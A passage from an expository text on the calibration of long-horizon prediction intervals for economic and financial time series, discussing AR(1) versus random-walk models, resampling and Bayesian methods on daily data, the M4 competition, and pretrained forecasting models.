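The first group, the stationary series, includes GDP growth and inflation, and the second includes interest rates and real exchange rates. No model worked for both groups. A random walk gave about the right median coverage for the second group, but its ten-year intervals for the first were almost seven times as wide as those from a model that treats years as independent. A more elaborate model, which estimates persistence from the slow movements in the data, had coverage close to the AR(1)'s in both groups.

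For the stationary series, the AR(1) improved coverage at ten years from 50 to 70 percent. The score didn't change much because the extra width roughly offset the reduction in penalties for misses. A user who needs the stated probability to be right would still prefer the AR(1).

The coverage rates for individual series are very noisy because each series has at most ten non-overlapping forecasts at ten years, four at 25 and two at 50. With ten independent forecasts, the measured coverage of a correct 68 percent interval has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so about half of all series would have coverage rates between 58 and 78 percent. For the AR(1) on stationary series, the middle half of the coverage rates ran from 61 to 80 percent at ten years, which is about what correct intervals would produce. At 50 years it ran from 28 to 80 percent, and Lunsford and West conclude that no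 model was well calibrated.

Two independent errors are also too few for calibration, because the rank rule requires at least three even for a 68 percent interval. A forecaster looking 50 years ahead from 150 years of data therefore has to rely on a model, or on errors from other countries that went through many of the same wars and recessions.

### Long horizons in daily data

With daily financial data, researchers can reproduce this shortage and still have enough outcomes to measure coverage. In *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series*, Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019) used each method to compute an interval for the average over the next 20 to 130 days from only 260 days of history, which contains just two separate 130-day periods. The full records were long enough to repeat the test at least a hundred times without overlap.

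One method resampled blocks of the past data to create many artificial histories and set the interval from percentiles of their averages. A Bayesian method allowed for several kinds of long-lasting movement and added a safeguard meant to maintain coverage in all of them. The formulas came from ARIMA-type models that allowed for slowly fading shocks and, where it helped coverage, changing volatility. Chudý and colleagues fitted these models either to daily data, averaging the forecasts, or directly to moving averages. The table gives the coverage of 90 percent intervals at 20 days, then at 130 days.

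| Series | Resampling | Bayesian | Formula, daily data | Formula, moving averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stock returns, 1926–2014 | 89.9%, 81.6% | 92.0%, 96.1% | 83.3%, 68.7% | 85.2%, 76.0% |
| Squared stock returns | 92.6%, 87.2% | 89.5%, 86.0% | 72.7%, 44.1% | 41.4%, 14.0% |
| US Treasury bill rate, 1954–2015 | 89.3%, 75.9% | 90.3%, 72.4% | 83.1%, 36.2% | 84.1%, 68.1% |

The formulas had the lowest coverage on all three series. Simulating future paths from the same fitted models did not reliably improve coverage. For stock returns at 130 days, simulation lowered coverage from 68.7 to 62.6 percent with daily data and from 76.0 to 73.7 percent with moving averages. The simulations still ran the resampled shocks through a model estimated from a single year.

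Resampling and the Bayesian method were closer to each other. For stock returns at 130 days, the Bayesian intervals covered 96 percent of outcomes and the resampled ones 82 percent, but the Bayesian intervals were almost twice as wide. Chudý and colleagues report no interval scores, but if the errors were normal and both sets of intervals were rescaled to 90 percent coverage, the Bayesian ones would still be about 20 percent wider. For the Treasury bill rate, resampling had slightly better coverage and slightly narrower intervals.

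Resampling also required assumptions. Before resampling, Chudý and colleagues decided how persistent each series was and transformed the squared returns and interest rates. Ignoring persistence can greatly reduce coverage. A simpler version of the Bayesian method assumed no lasting movements, and its 90 percent intervals for the average Treasury bill rate covered only 25 percent of outcomes at 130 days.

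### The M4 competition and pretrained models

The M4 competition in 2018 was an early large test of prediction intervals on many kinds of series. The organizers reported the gap between each method's coverage and 95 percent alongside the scaled interval score, according to their page, MOFC's *M4 competition*. A method's gap can be small just because its errors offset each other.

Wang and colleagues found that exponential smoothing covered far too few outcomes on the yearly series, while the winner of the M4 competition came close to 95 percent coverage over all series. The winner was a hybrid of statistical and machine-learning methods, which *The M4 Competition* calls the biggest surprise of the results. Nearly correct average coverage was therefore possible on these data, but the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from calibration, because the winner's point forecasts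 were also better.

Pretrained models have since become the main alternative to fitting a model to each series. Adler and colleagues compared five pretrained models with two other forecasting methods and found that the pretrained models were consistently better calibrated. Their tests included long forecasts in which a model uses its own output as input for later steps.

Such forecasts can become overconfident. Suppose a model forecasts a random walk 12 steps at a time, feeding its point forecasts back in as if they were observed data. At step 24, its interval accounts for only 12 of the 24 shocks, so an "80 percent" interval covers 64 percent of outcomes. Feeding back many simulated paths instead of one point forecast preserves the uncertainty from the first 12 steps.

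### Where calibration won and where structure won

Calibration on past errors outperformed the analytic formula most clearly when the formula had the wrong pattern of uncertainty and the right pattern appeared many times in past data. The mortality formula did not account for the difference between winter and autumn, and the exchange-rate formula depended on an unresolved choice between two models. When the formula was already nearly right, calibration gave no benefit for one-month exchange-rate forecasts and probably only a small improvement for monthly sales.

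Calibration did badly when it had to estimate many separate widths from a few errors each. As in the break-even rule, a biased but steady width can beat an unbiased but noisy one. The successful methods estimated fewer quantities. For mortality, a smooth seasonal curve replaced separate percentiles for each week, and for German growth, an S-shaped curve replaced separate widths for 525 horizons. Both methods still used past forecasts to estimate the size of the errors.

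At horizons of several decades, both the width and the pattern of the intervals have to come from the model, and the assumption about persistence matters most. An AR(1) did reasonably well for growth and inflation up to 25 years ahead, but interest rates required a model closer to a random walk. A forecaster who chose the wrong model could get intervals that were several times too wide or that missed most outcomes, and would have to wait decades for enough new errors to find out.
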